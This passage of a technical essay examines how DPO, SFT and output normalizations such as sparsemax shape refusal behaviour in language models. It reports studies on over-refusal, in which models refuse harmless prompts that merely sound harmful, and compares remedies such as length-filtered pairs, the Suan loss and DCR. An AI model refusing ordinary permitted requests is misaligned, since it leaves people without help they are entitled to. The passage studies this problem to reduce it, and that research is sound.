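For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = H_+ \cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2$$

*H*₊ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and *H*₋ is the same sum for the rejected response. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred one.

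The score depends partly on the lengths of the two responses. Suppose every hidden state has length 1 and any two have a dot product of 0.6. If both responses have 10 tokens, the score is 60 − 64 = −4. Doubling the length of the rejected response raises the score to 56, while doubling the preferred response instead lowers it to −128. In real data, the pairs with high scores also often had longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues therefore corrected for length when they used the score to filter data.

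To test the score, researchers sorted the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a subset's score, the more probability the preferred responses lost, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring subsets they gained probability. Neither the edit distance between the two responses in a pair nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the losses.

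CHES contains no token probabilities. The full result multiplies each product of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which is the dot product of the prediction errors at the two positions. A different normalization would change this part of the result only through those coefficients. Razin and colleagues found that most of them were positive and set them all to 1 in CHES. The score still ranks the subsets correctly, which suggests that the hidden states matter more than the exact form of the output function, although every model in the test used the softmax.

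For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again. Adding an SFT term, which rewards the preferred response directly, to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

Filtering may have worked better because it mostly left pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, where the difference is refusal itself. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to score high, so the filter tended to remove them. An SFT term makes the preferred refusals more likely, but the DPO term still trains on the small differences between near-identical responses. Training on more clearly distinct responses from a range of models also avoided the problem, with the full DPO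 loss and the softmax unchanged. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly treats near-identical pairs as noisy comparisons rather than direct targets for a fixed loss.

### How safety training adds too many refusals

DPO can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless prompts. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models from eight families, first on ordinary instructions and then on a safety preference dataset. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, made the models safest but also increased over-refusal and made their answers worse. In Gemma-2, both methods lowered the probability of the preferred responses. IPO caused little over-refusal but improved safety only slightly.

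The paper's own loss, Suan, reduces the update for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, the update has about 2% of its maximum weight. DPO starts at half of its maximum weight whatever the two probabilities are, because it measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. Suan also pulls the probabilities of both responses back toward their reference values. It made the model almost as safe as DPO did, without the increase in over-refusal.

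The two DPO results are compatible because the experiments started from different models. Razin and colleagues began with models that already refused most unsafe prompts, so their preference pairs mostly compared two refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa began with models that had no safety training. The softmax was the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether DPO adds or removes refusals.

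Plain SFT can also cause over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process".

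Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability of a list of refusal phrases while they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B. This probability rose at the same time for a harmful prompt, a harmless prompt that sounded harmful, and an ordinary question about hurricanes. For ordinary prompts, it reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, even though the quality of the answers did not drop.

Lu and colleagues attribute the spread of refusals from harmful to harmful-sounding prompts to one of the three factors in Ren's thesis, the similarity between examples. Using 25 prompts of each kind, they estimated how similar the two kinds' gradients were at the first response token. The similarity was high and stayed nearly constant during SFT, so learning to refuse one kind carried over to the other.

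Their remedy, DCR, adds a stage before safety training. It freezes the later layers and trains those up to the middle of the network to separate the activations of 500 harmful prompts from those of 250 prompts that only sound harmful. The table compares DCR with standard safety training and with a version that adds the harmful-sounding prompts to the SFT examples. The first three numeric columns show the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered, and the last two show the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

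| Model | Answered, standard | Answered, examples added | Answered, DCR | Safe, standard | Safe, DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

DCR cut Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 66% to 29% with almost no loss of safety. The added examples reduced refusals less, although they used the same harmful-sounding prompts. This supports the view that similar representations cause much of the over-refusal. However, DCR also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 56% to 51%, and a judge model preferred the DCR version's answers to the standard version's in only 46% of comparisons.

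### What would exact zeros change?

No known experiment has measured refusals in a language model with a sparsemax or entmax output, so the effect of a different normalization can only be inferred. Replacing the softmax would change how probabilities respond to the logits. For example, at (2, −5), the last row of the earlier example, sparsemax would give "Yes" a probability of 1 instead of 0.73. But prompts with similar internal representations would still have similar representations, and the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" would still be similar. Training would also push in the same direction at the first differing token, because the normalization cancels there.

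A different output normalization would change how gradually refusals appear. Suppose the first token starts either a refusal or an answer. The table shows the probability of refusal for different gaps between the two tokens' logits.

| Refusal logit minus answer logit | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 16.9% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
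| 1 | 73.1% | 83.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

Under the softmax, a model has some chance of refusing any prompt. A sparse normalization sets many of these probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of refusing a harmless question under the softmax, its logit for refusing is 2.2 below its logit for answering. With the same logits, a sparse model would always answer the question.

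The same holds for rare failures. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the normalization gives it a probability of zero, it never appears. But exact zeros make a model more consistent in whatever it already tends to do, so a rare correct refusal would also disappear. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one sample out of ten would, with the same logits, comply every time.

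The benefit also exists only when the model samples its tokens, and top-p sampling can already remove a rare opening from a softmax model without retraining. A network trained with a sparse loss would also learn different logits, so the exact thresholds in the table wouldn't apply to it.

A minority of harmful prompts are close enough to the boundary between refusing and complying for sampling to change the response. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled responses to 876 harmful prompts from four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one kind of response (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1. Numerical differences on the graphics card and errors by the judge model cause the variation at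 temperature zero, so sampling accounts for most of the increase. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable.

Larsen's results don't show that removing unlikely tokens would make models safer. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, although Larsen suspects that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. Five samples per setting would also miss nearly all events with a probability of 0.1%.

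*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of a refusal threshold, and it keeps the softmax. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to begin every response with a token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The model produces the refusal token only if that token's softmax probability exceeds a threshold the developer chooses. They tested this on 1,000 requests that the model should decline and 379 that it should answer. Lowering the threshold increased both correct and mistaken refusals, so adjusting the threshold alone reduces one kind of error, answering requests the model should decline, at the expense of refusing more requests it should answer.

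With sparsemax, the logits would determine when refusals begin, instead of a developer choosing the threshold. To refuse whenever the softmax probability exceeds 10%, as Jain and colleagues' method allows, a developer would have to add a constant to the refusal logit and then take the top token.

Sparse outputs could also hide over-refusal while it develops. As safety training begins to affect harmless prompts, the refusal logit on those prompts rises. Under softmax, the refusal probability rises with it, which is how Lu and colleagues noticed the problem early. Under sparsemax, that probability would stay at zero until the logit gap reached −1, then climb to 100% over the next two units. Developers would have to monitor the logits to detect the problem early.

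The same limitation would affect corrections. SFT could still restore a missing refusal, but reinforcement learning couldn't reward a refusal whose first token has zero probability. It also couldn't penalize a harmful opening just below the threshold, which a little more fine-tuning on unrelated data could bring back.
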